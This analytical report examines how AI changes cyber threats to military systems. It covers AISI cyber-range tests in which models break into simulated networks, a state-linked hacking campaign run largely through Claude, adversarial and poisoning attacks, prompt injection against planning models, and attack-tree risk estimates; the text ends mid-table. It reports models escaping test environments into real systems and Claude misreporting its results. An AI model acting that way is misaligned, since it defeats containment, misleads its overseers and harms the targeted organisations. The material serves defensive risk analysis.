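Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. An attacker weighs expected gain against cost and expected penalty, and these changes mostly lower the cost. AI models do work that used to take experts weeks, so a less skilled team can exploit harder flaws, and one team can work on many targets at once.

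Even if attackers' goals stay the same, a lower cost changes which targets are worth attacking. The following figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected penalty | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 20% |
| Smallest gain that justifies an attempt | $1.25 million | $275,000 |

With $1 million, the team can pay for 200 attempts instead of five, and expect 40 successes instead of one if it finds enough targets. A supply depot's computers that were never worth an expert's time may now be worth attacking. The penalty also matters more, because it is now most of what the attacker stands to lose. Deterrence may therefore work better against cheap attacks than expensive ones, provided the victim can identify the attacker.

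AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said that AI tools let attackers combine minor flaws into a major breach, which only elite hackers could do before (Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026)). This could raise many novices and criminals by a tier or two on the Defense Science Board's scale. AI helps less with the methods that distinguish the top tiers, such as bribing an employee or tampering with a shipment, and a person still has to carry a USB stick across an air gap.

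### What the latest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI published its latest results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Results from 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
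| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April. The two older ranges are small, undefended networks, and AISI gave the models their initial access. Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers planted no route for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

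Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. There was also no security team watching. An alert team might have noticed an intruder within five hours, although the operators in GAO's review of American weapons often failed to notice testers for much longer. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also consistent with a true success rate of about 80%.

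The disabled safeguards matter less for a state than for an amateur, because a state can build its own model or remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability, and a later test found a smaller gap. AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. Planners should still expect capable states to have something like GPT-6.2 Astra's ability before long, if they don't already.

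AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which means the length grows almost sixfold a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

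When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's source code is public, but an attacker would usually have to steal a weapon's code or capture a copy of its software.

None of these tests involved a weapon or a military network, but during security evaluations last summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments and into real systems. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The incidents are good evidence that models can exploit real organisations' ordinary mistakes, but a success rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has counted the systems that would have kept the models out.

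### A Chinese campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including looking for flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. A group limited by staff time could attack five to ten times as many targets if its people did only 10–20% of the work. But Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

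The percentage also measures effort, not importance, and the few human decisions may have mattered most. The account comes from Anthropic alone, which could see how the group used Claude but didn't publish the technical details outsiders would need to check its claims. The case is strong evidence that state-backed hackers have delegated much of an operation to a model, but weaker evidence about how much the model improved their chances of success. The model is also now more than a year old.

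More attackers have since adopted such tools. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that exploitation had not yet risen in line with the number of newly found flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers so far mostly use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. States may also be saving new flaws for a war.

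### Stanton's tenfold rise

On 10 September Lieutenant General Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, warned a conference in Washington of a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities. News reports differ on which vulnerabilities he meant. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* says he meant zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't had time to fix. It quotes him as saying their number had multiplied "by a factor of ten, a changed order of magnitude". Raw Story, summarising the *Washington Post*, describes a tenfold spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks.

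DefenseScoop's version is more specific and comes from a report on the speech itself, so the figure most likely counts newly found flaws rather than attacks or known flaws that the Pentagon has yet to repair. However, "zero-day" is the reporter's paraphrase. Neither account gives a starting number, a time period or a list of the software involved, so it is unclear whether Stanton meant flaws in the Pentagon's own networks or in software generally.

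The figure of a tenfold rise in zero-day discoveries is best read as a senior official's rough estimate of how fast defenders' work is growing. People can count a zero-day only after somebody finds it, and many of these flaws may have been there for decades, so the rise doesn't mean that software has become ten times worse. Some of the flaws may also be out of any attacker's reach.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) attributes the danger to old flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, not to new methods of attack.

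Stanton said that for three decades the military had not maintained its networks and data the way it maintains tanks and ships, and had put off repairs and upgrades. The risk was moderate while defenders concentrated on critical flaws and attackers found the minor ones too laborious to exploit. Stanton said that AI can now chain seemingly insignificant flaws together to achieve a serious effect. Minor flaws that a programme office left unrepaired in 2010 may therefore be useful to an attacker today.

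Old systems may suffer most for two other reasons. First, nobody may have searched their code thoroughly, because human experts were expensive and had more attractive targets. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports new findings in embedded software, the code inside equipment such as the industrial controllers found in many weapons. Second, old weapons often share commercial software with ordinary offices. When the maker publishes a fix, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was, so a weapon becomes easier to attack if it can't install the fix within days, as an office might.

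An old system with few connections still has some protection, because AI makes flaws easier to find but doesn't by itself create a route to them. Attackers also don't need AI for the easiest attacks, such as looking up a weapon's default password. In September, government and industry leaders said that simple attacks remained far more consequential than anything AI was doing (Geller, 2026, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*).

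### The race to repair

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. They have an advantage if they hold the source code and can test a weapon openly for as long as they like. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-assisted defence during what they consider a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Several of these companies sell the models such a surge would use, but the record numbers of fixes support their claim that AI can help defenders.

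Once defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Stanton said in June that his team could not do this across the Pentagon's network fast enough without help from industry (AFCEA's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting*). An attacker needs only one flaw that works. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that AI therefore favours attackers for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely.

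Stanton gave an example of why they can't. If an AI agent changes a network setting that nobody understands, it may cut off the radio of a soldier who is under fire. An attacker's agent that crashes a machine by mistake may do the attacker very little harm. Stanton wants people to understand what each agent does before they deploy it, and he suggested testing changes on a digital copy of the network, which is sensible but takes time.

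Outages in November 2026 showed that even routine patching can disrupt a network. For three days, disruptions affected the internal network that staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, use to share classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The patches were for PHP, a common programming language.

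Clayton's explanation is credible because CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for it. AI's role is less certain. Clayton said AI had made flaws quicker to identify, and Senator Mark Warner said this pressures organisations to patch everything at once. But Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) reported that it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw in PHP. The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities kept working.

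Banks, Microsoft's email service and American air traffic had failures at around the same time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each had a different cause, and officials blamed old technology for the halt in flights, which lasted more than four hours (ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026)). Postponing upgrades evidently has its own risks. But if one update in 100 breaks something, a system updated ten times a year will fail about once a decade, and one updated 100 times a year will fail about once a year. In a war, such a failure could help the enemy as much as a successful attack.

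### Who gains?

The answer depends mainly on how quickly the owner can repair a weapon. Suppose both sides learn of each flaw at the same time, and AI raises the number of flaws found in a weapon from two to 20 a year. The average number of known but unrepaired flaws is the number found per year multiplied by the years each takes to repair.

| Weapon | Flaws found per year | Time to repair each | Average number unrepaired |
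|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to update, before AI | 2 | 30 days | 0.16 |
| Quick to update, with AI | 20 | 1 day | 0.05 |
| Slow to update, before AI | 2 | 2 years | 4 |
| Slow to update, with AI | 20 | 2 years | 40 |

When a weapon can be patched quickly, the defender gains, because AI speeds up repairs more than the discovery of flaws. For other weapons, AI may help write a fix in an afternoon, but the fix still has to wait for flight tests or for a ship to return to port. In those cases the attacker gains, as long as they can reach the weapon.

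These figures exclude flaws that an attacker finds and keeps secret. They also depend on a steady supply of flaws, but code that seldom changes contains a limited number. The owner of an old missile could use AI to search all its software for flaws and fix those it finds in one large upgrade, leaving fewer for an attacker. The developer of a new weapon can do the same before delivery. The disadvantage of slowly updated weapons may therefore be greatest in the next few years, when AI can find their flaws but the upgrades haven't arrived.

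The speed of repair also affects whether attackers save their exploits for a war. If the defender has a 5% chance each year of finding and fixing a flaw, an exploit for it has an 86% chance of still working after three years. If AI raises the yearly chance of a fix to 50%, the exploit's chance of still working falls to 12.5%. An attacker with an exploit for a quickly updated system therefore has reason to use it soon, but an exploit for a weapon that takes years to update keeps more of its value.

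The owner of a weapon that is slow to patch can also reduce access to it while waiting for a fix. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). A weapon that can't be patched that quickly depends more on limiting exposure. Its owner can disconnect it from networks it doesn't need and restrict what technicians plug into it. This works better for a stored missile than for a drone or an air-defence radar, which has to keep exchanging data with other systems while the enemy is looking for a way in.

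## Does an AI component make a military system more exposed?

An enemy can use AI to find flaws in a radar that has no AI of its own, so a successful attack on a system that contains a trained model doesn't prove that the model made the attack easier. The fair comparison is with a baseline system that has the same mission and attackers but relies on older software, human analysts or both. Almost any new part adds vulnerabilities, but it may also remove some that the baseline has.

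Enemies deceived older software too. During the Vietnam War, American computers processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to help attack the North Vietnamese supply system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the project as mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground".

### The case for greater exposure

Much of the argument that AI makes a system more exposed than its baseline comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), especially Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020). The argument requires five premises.

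1. An AI component adds susceptibilities that the baseline lacks.
2. Attackers can reach some of them without entering a network.
3. They are hard to repair.
4. Capable attackers want to exploit them.
5. The AI component doesn't remove enough old vulnerabilities to make up for the new ones.

Lohn makes the first four claims but not the fifth, and he points out that systems without AI also have vulnerabilities. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, writes that AI-enabled systems are highly vulnerable "in ways that traditional military platforms are not". This too is mainly a claim about the kind of vulnerability, and a system can be vulnerable in new ways without being more vulnerable overall.

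### New weaknesses in systems that already have many

Lohn demonstrated one of the new weaknesses with a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. A common image classifier was 85.8% confident that the photograph showed a castle. A program then changed the pixels so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and the classifier became 99.9% confident that the photograph showed a triceratops. The program had at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

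Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and he compares having one to recovering a crashed spy drone. He notes that it would be harder to make a classifier choose a particular wrong label without a copy.

Programmers can't read the code to find the weaknesses an AI model acquires in training. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) explains that these weaknesses come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers therefore often can't predict them before training the model, and they can't test every possible input afterwards.

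Some weapons already have weaknesses that are easier to exploit than an AI component. Testers of one American weapon guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and an attacker who can do that has little need to fool the AI. But other attackers may have no way to reach the login screen, so fooling the AI could still be useful to them.

### Attacks from outside the network

Neither evasion nor poisoning requires the attacker to break into the target system. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, says some attacks don't need a computer, because a few pieces of tape on a road sign may be enough. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that small stickers on the road could make a self-steering Tesla swerve. A surveillance aircraft is open to similar tricks because it has to observe whatever the enemy puts in front of it.

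Evidence from one civilian use of AI supports Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary intrusion is often more practical than a computed attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines models that watch computer networks for intruders. It cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to get past such a model. They thought the most practical attack was to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

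But intrusion requires access to the computers. An enemy in battle may lack that access but still control how its own vehicles look. The evidence against gradient-based attacks also doesn't apply to simple tricks, such as the tyres on Russian bombers. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Outsiders can reach a model without entering a network, but they will probably use cruder methods than researchers usually study, and they may never learn whether those methods worked.

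### Can the owner repair a trained model?

Lohn argues that fixing a trained model is more like fixing a hardware flaw, which is notoriously difficult, than installing a software patch. He also argues that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack on it. Defences tend to work against only some kinds of attack. For example, a defence that works against attackers who limit the average change to each pixel may fail against attackers who limit the largest change to any pixel.

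The opposing view is that an owner who knows about a trick can train the model to resist it, as RAND did with its simulated radar reflectors. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* similarly argues that when a model identifies enemy vehicles, operators may not know at the time whether a label is correct, but they can in principle check it later and retrain the model if it was wrong.

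Musser and colleagues, including Lohn, give both sides some support in their report on a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022. Retraining a model to fix a weakness may be expensive, make the model less accurate on normal inputs, or not be feasible at all, and a fix may not carry over to the next version. But if the owner updates a model often, its weaknesses may not last long, and an attack designed for one version may fail on the next.

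The two sides are partly talking about different things, because retraining can remove a known trick but not the model's general tendency to have such weaknesses. One repair may be enough unless the enemy can keep inventing tricks, in which case the owner may never finish. Lohn's comparison with software is also a weaker argument against AI in a weapon than in an office, because a retrained classifier may have to wait for flight tests, but so does the fix for a conventional flaw.

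In January the Pentagon required adoption of the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Frequent replacement shortens how long an attack stays useful, but it also gives testers less time to find each new model's weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its evaluation capacity to keep up.

An owner could also train a "robust" model, one that is harder to mislead in the first place. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, report that this can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, they derive a simple break-even rule for when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting:

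z = A × p

The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for a robust model is z = A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

The simple rule treats every error as equally costly. In a war, an error that the enemy has arranged may cost far more than a random one. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

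z = kpA ÷ (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10 and the other figures unchanged, the owner could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points instead of about one. Both formulas overstate the robust model's advantage, because they assume every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one.

### Do capable attackers want to?

Lohn expects military systems to be at greater risk than some other models because they face well-funded attackers with strong motives. He accepts that a system that recommends films is at little risk, since few people would gain much by fooling it. The workshop participants likewise expected attacks mainly where attackers could make money or gain a strategic advantage.

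Raff and colleagues are more sceptical. They reviewed reported attacks and concluded that many threats to AI are either too unlikely to justify a robust model or better handled by ordinary safeguards, such as digital signatures on training data. The workshop report also says that most attacks had occurred in research settings, though it mentions some evidence of real ones. Lohn told SIGNAL in 2022, in an article that CSET reprinted, that he believed real attackers had already struck. This is weak evidence, since he said that companies were reluctant to discuss it and that it was "more of a nod and a wink".

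But Raff and colleagues wrote about the average organisation. One of their examples of an unlikely target is a model for internal use that never deals with customers. A model that detects enemy tanks gives the enemy a strong motive to attack it, because the tank crews may die if it finds them. Major Conti's proposal in Articles of War to poison foreign models is one sign of such a motive. The lack of public cases is also less reassuring for armies than for companies, since armies may classify attacks on their systems.

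Even so, an army with a strong motive to defeat a system may prefer to do it without attacking the model.

### What the AI component replaces

The fifth premise is the weakest, because people and radio links have vulnerabilities of their own. The invented army that fooled German analysts in 1944 included inflatable tanks. The Belfer Center argues that fooling a model may take much less effort, because those decoys had to look like tanks, while a few stray marks may mislead an algorithm. Some tricks that a person would ignore can therefore work on a model, and many others can work on both.

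But people have weaknesses that a model lacks. They get tired, miss things after hours of watching empty roads, and may accept a bribe. If a classifier replaces 50 analysts, a foreign intelligence service has 50 fewer people to recruit, although the engineers who build and update the classifier are new targets.

Sometimes an AI component removes the most important route for attacking a system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, in which a drone completes its strike even if it loses contact with its pilot. Ukrainian companies are developing it mainly to overcome Russian jamming. One of them, TAF Drones, sells a module that it says lets a drone hit a moving target after communication is lost.

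Because of cases like this, the five premises can't establish that AI always makes a military system more exposed, though they may still be true of a particular system. Wood and colleagues argue for judging each type of military AI separately, because criticisms of one often don't apply to another.

### When an added route helps an attacker

Suppose an attacker would gain $10 million by defeating a system. The old route costs $500,000 and works 60% of the time. A new route through the AI component costs $1.5 million and works 30% of the time. The attacker has time for only one route, faces no penalty, and picks the one with the higher expected gain after costs. These figures are invented for illustration.

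| Situation | Balance of old route | Balance of new route | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are open | $5.5m | $1.5m | 60% | 60% |
| Other defences close the old route in both systems | −$0.1m | $1.5m | No attack | 30% |
| The AI component itself closes the old route | −$0.1m | $1.5m | 60% | 30% |
| The attacker lacks the skill for the old route | Not available | $1.5m | No attack | 30% |
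| The owner notices and reverses most attacks by the old route | $0.7m | $1.2m | 12% | 27% |

When both routes are open, the AI component has added a real vulnerability, but the attacker ignores it and the risk stays the same.

An attacker with more time might prepare both routes and use the second if the first fails. If the two are independent, this would add 0.4 × 30% = 12 percentage points to the chance of success, worth $1.2 million. The new route costs $1.5 million, so the attacker still ignores it. But if it cost only $200,000, the attacker would prepare both, and the chance of success would rise to 72%. An inferior route is therefore harmless only if it is also expensive. A calculated pattern that takes a year of research may be expensive enough, but a few old tyres are too cheap.

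In the second and third rows, closing the old route means cutting its chance of success to 4%, too low to be worth trying. If other defences would have closed that route anyway, the AI component gives the attacker a way back in. But if the AI component closed it, for example by letting a drone fly without its radio link, the system is safer than before despite its new weakness.

Saltini warns that attacks on AI may take few resources, so armed groups and poorer states could disrupt operations that they otherwise couldn't. This is more plausible for some methods than others. Almost anyone can publish a post with a hidden instruction for a language model, but few groups could design a patch that still fools an image-recognition model when it's on a moving truck in poor light.

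**Attacks that are hard to notice.** In the last row, the owner notices and reverses 80% of successful attacks by the old route, but only 10% of those on the model. The attacker therefore switches to the model, even though attacks on it succeed half as often. Neal Ziring, a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Agency, said in 2022 that research on detecting attacks on AI was "far less mature" than research on carrying them out. Detection may have improved in the four years since.

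### How large the loss could be

An AI component can increase the loss from an attack without changing the attack's chance of success. One reason is that copies of a model tend to fail together. Suppose ten air-defence posts each rely on their own analyst, and an enemy's trick has an independent 10% chance of fooling each one. In a second force, all ten posts use the same model, and the trick has a 10% chance of fooling all ten copies at once.

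Each force loses one post on average. But the force with analysts has about a 0.16% chance of losing five or more, while the force with the shared model has a 10% chance of losing all ten. If the defence can survive the loss of two posts but not five, the shared model is far more dangerous, and would be even if it were twice as hard to fool.

Many parts of the American military use the same AI models. Elbaum writes that the military's most advanced systems, including Maven and Anduril's Lattice, depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok can now handle sensitive unclassified information on GenAI.mil. A weakness in either model could affect otherwise unrelated offices.

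In May the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If units use different models, they are less likely to all fail in the same way, though Lohn notes that one altered picture can fool several classifiers. A system without AI can also fail as a whole, because human errors aren't fully independent. The German analysts of 1944 looked at the same balloons and served under the same mistaken commanders.

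Speed is another reason, because the loss from a hidden error grows with the number of decisions made before somebody notices. US Central Command reached 1,000 targets a day at the start of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven for a later rate of 5,000 in one day, or one every 17 seconds. If an attacker made 1% of the targets wrong and officers took six hours to notice, the system would produce two or three wrong targets at the lower rate and 12 or 13 at the higher one.

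Officers who rely heavily on the model may also take longer to notice a mistake. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage officers to defer to the model. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, adds that algorithms increasingly determine which information and options commanders see. An officer can't spot a mistake if the system has filtered out the evidence of it.

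Some attackers would want their attack to be noticed. The Belfer Center describes an attack that makes a security system raise so many false alarms that its operators switch it off. How much the military loses then depends on whether the operators can do the job without it. Saltini recommends that militaries stay able to return to manual control, which requires people who still know how to do the work.

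### Four systems compared

| System | Main new route | Access the attacker needs | Motive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead-image classifier | Disguises and decoys that mislead the model | Control of the objects in view, plus a similar model for calculated patterns | Strong in war and in the months before it | Analysts who look at some of the images |
| Drone's onboard target recognition | Disguised or dummy targets | Control of how the target looks; a captured drone helps | Strong, mostly in war | A pilot who steers by radio or cable |
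| Language model for planning | Instructions and false claims in what the model reads | The ability to publish where the system looks | Strong in war and useful to spies in peacetime | Staff officers with older analysis software |
| Logistics predictor | False records of stock, use or repairs | Usually an insider, a supplier or a network break-in | Moderate in peacetime, strong before an offensive | Fixed schedules or older forecasting software |

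A classifier for overhead images is more vulnerable to disguises than a full staff of analysts would be, but few armed forces have enough analysts to look at every image. Suppose analysts can look at 20% of the images and spot 90% of the vehicles in them, which means they find 18% of all the vehicles. A classifier that checks every image and normally finds 80% of the vehicles would still find more than twice as many as the analysts if enemy disguises cut its rate to 40%.

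The owner can also keep the images, retrain the model after discovering a trick, and search them again. The classifier is therefore probably a net improvement, as long as people regularly check a sample of the images in which it found nothing. Otherwise, a disguise that works could go unnoticed for months.

Where jamming is heavy, a drone with onboard target recognition is less exposed than one that depends on a radio link. Disguises and dummies are a new weakness, but a pilot who loses the video feed to jamming can't hit anything. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. A drone that recognises its own targets is more exposed to deception than these, but it has no cable to snag or limit its range.

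How easily an enemy can deceive the drone depends heavily on its training. Wood and colleagues note that the maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. At 24 frames per second, that would be less than ten hours of film, and they question whether it is enough. The answer also depends on how varied the frames are, because 800,000 varied photographs would teach a model far more than ten hours of footage of the same road.

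Among the four systems, the case that AI increases exposure is strongest for the **language model for planning**. An attacker may need only to publish text, so weaker attackers can attempt it, and the officers who read the model's summary may never see the text that altered it. Officers in the baseline system might believe a false post, but neither they nor an older search program would follow an instruction hidden in it.

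The possible loss is also large because one model does many jobs. According to the Brennan Center, the military used Claude in Maven to simulate battlefield scenarios and speed up target analysis. Defense One (2026) reported in March that an Anthropic official's main worry was that the company hadn't validated the model for compiling lists of targets. That worry is about ordinary reliability rather than attack, but nobody can tell when an enemy has made a model err more without knowing how often it normally errs.

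A model that drafts plans is also harder to repair than one that classifies images. If a classifier mislabels a tank, analysts can correct the label and retrain it, but a plan has no single correct answer to train on. The increase in exposure should be small if the model reads only trusted reports and drafts text that officers check against the originals. It is large if the model reads the open web and can send orders or change records without approval.

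A logistics predictor is barely more exposed than its non-AI baseline. Lohn imagines an attacker who poisons the data of a system that orders parts automatically, so that it halves the next month's delivery of tank oil to Syria whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan. The attacker could then cause a shortage by sending extra screws.

But an attacker who can alter supply records could usually mislead older forecasting software with the same false figures, or just cancel the oil order. Saltini acknowledges that attacks can also disable logistics systems that don't use AI. Lohn adds that models with few inputs are often harder to evade, and that their owners are more likely to notice poisoned data.

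The difference grows if the predictor keeps learning from new records that nobody checks, because an attacker can then gradually shift its forecasts. A rule like the one about screws would also be easier to hide in a trained model than in software whose rules an engineer can read. But a supply officer who approves each order would probably ask why half the oil was missing.

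## Estimating vulnerability before a system is used

Before a military puts a new system into service, it has to estimate how vulnerable the system is without having seen a real enemy attack it. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking four questions about each AI system and its mission.

1. Does the enemy want to interfere with it?
2. What could the enemy plausibly do to change the AI's output?
3. What would that cost the enemy?
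4. What could the owner do in return, such as retraining the model, and at what cost?

The answer to the last question determines how long an attack will keep working. According to the RAND researchers, the time it takes to notice an attack varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and putting it into use then takes hours for a software update or weeks if people must be trained in new tactics. If an owner needs 180 days to notice a disguise and 14 days to deal with it, 93% of the disguise's useful life is over before the repair starts. That owner would gain more from checking a sample of the images in which the model found nothing than from retraining the model faster.

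The four questions don't say how to combine the answers when an attack has many steps. Attack trees do.

### A drone's attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to cause a loss that a system's owner fears. The loss is at the top, called the root, and the ways to cause it are divided below into smaller and smaller steps, ending in the leaves. Bryant gives each leaf of a hypothetical drone's tree a probability and calculates upwards to the root.

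If the attacker must complete two steps, they form an "and" branch:

P = p₁ × p₂

If either step is enough, they form an "or" branch, and the attacker fails only if both steps fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Both formulas assume that the steps are independent. In one of Bryant's "and" branches, an attacker sends a false navigation message over the data bus that connects the drone's internal equipment. The attacker must control a device on the bus (0.01) and get the message accepted (0.45), so the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. Elsewhere the article gives 0.30 for what appears to be the same second step, which would lower the result to 0.003. The difference hardly matters here, because other routes are much more likely to succeed.

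Finding numbers for the leaves is harder. Bryant prefers historical data where they exist, and uses them to estimate the threat from insiders. A Pentagon research centre found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information between 1985 and 2017. The military and civilian workforce shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million over that period, so the rate was 83 cases in roughly 86 million person-years, or about one in a million per person per year. Bryant then assumes that nine out of ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000.

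- With 200 operators, the chance that at least one is such an insider is about 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.002.
- With 50 people who hold encryption keys, it is about 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005.

Bryant doesn't say what period these probabilities cover, but the data give a yearly rate. Over 30 years of service with 200 operators, the chance rises to 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be a spy. A foreign intelligence service that wants the encryption key will concentrate on the 50 people who hold it, so the rate among them could be far higher than the workforce average.

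Where there are no data, Bryant builds a simple model from a survey. He asked cyber testers to estimate the chance of success for each combination of five attacker goals, three levels of component security and three levels of engineering quality, which made 45 questions. An earlier version needed 720 questions and was impractical. A regression on the answers then gives a probability for any similar component. Bryant cites research showing that such models usually outperform direct estimates by the same experts, partly because people give inconsistent answers when they face the same problem twice.

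Direct expert judgement is the last resort, and Bryant uses it for six leaves. One of these estimates is a 7% chance that an attacker takes over the drone's ground station through SIPR, the Pentagon's network for secret information. Bryant argues that 7% is more useful than "low" because people can dispute and test it.

### Choosing what to protect

Sensitivity analysis shows which leaf has the greatest effect on the root. The simplified tree below uses four values from Bryant's article and assumes that each route alone would let the attacker take control of the drone. The attacker's total chance of success is 7.6%, which differs from Bryant's total because his tree has more branches. Elasticity is the percentage change in this total for a 1% change in a leaf's value.

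| Route | Chance of success | Total if the owner halves this chance | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station, through SIPR | 7% | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| False message on the internal bus | 0.45% | 7.4% | 0.05 |
| Insider among the operators | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.02 |
| Insider with an encryption key | 0.05% | 7.6% | 0.01 |

The ground station is the place to start, and Bryant reaches the same conclusion with the full tree. The owner still has to compare costs, since halving a large risk may be much more expensive than halving a small one.

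An AI component adds a branch to an attack tree only if the root is broad enough. An enemy who disguises a tank doesn't take control of the drone, so the disguise belongs in a tree whose root is "drone fails to hit its target because of an attack", but not in one whose root is "attacker controls the drone".

Under that root, an AI branch might have four "and" steps. The enemy designs a disguise that fools a similar model (50%), the disguise also fools the drone's model (40%), it works at the drone's distance and angle (50%), and nobody notices in time (60%). Multiplying these gives the branch a 6% chance of success (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). The figures for jamming and disguise are invented. The assessor needs a second tree for the baseline to find out whether the AI component makes the drone more exposed.

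| Route | Drone steered by radio | Drone that recognises its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | 7.6% | 7.6% |
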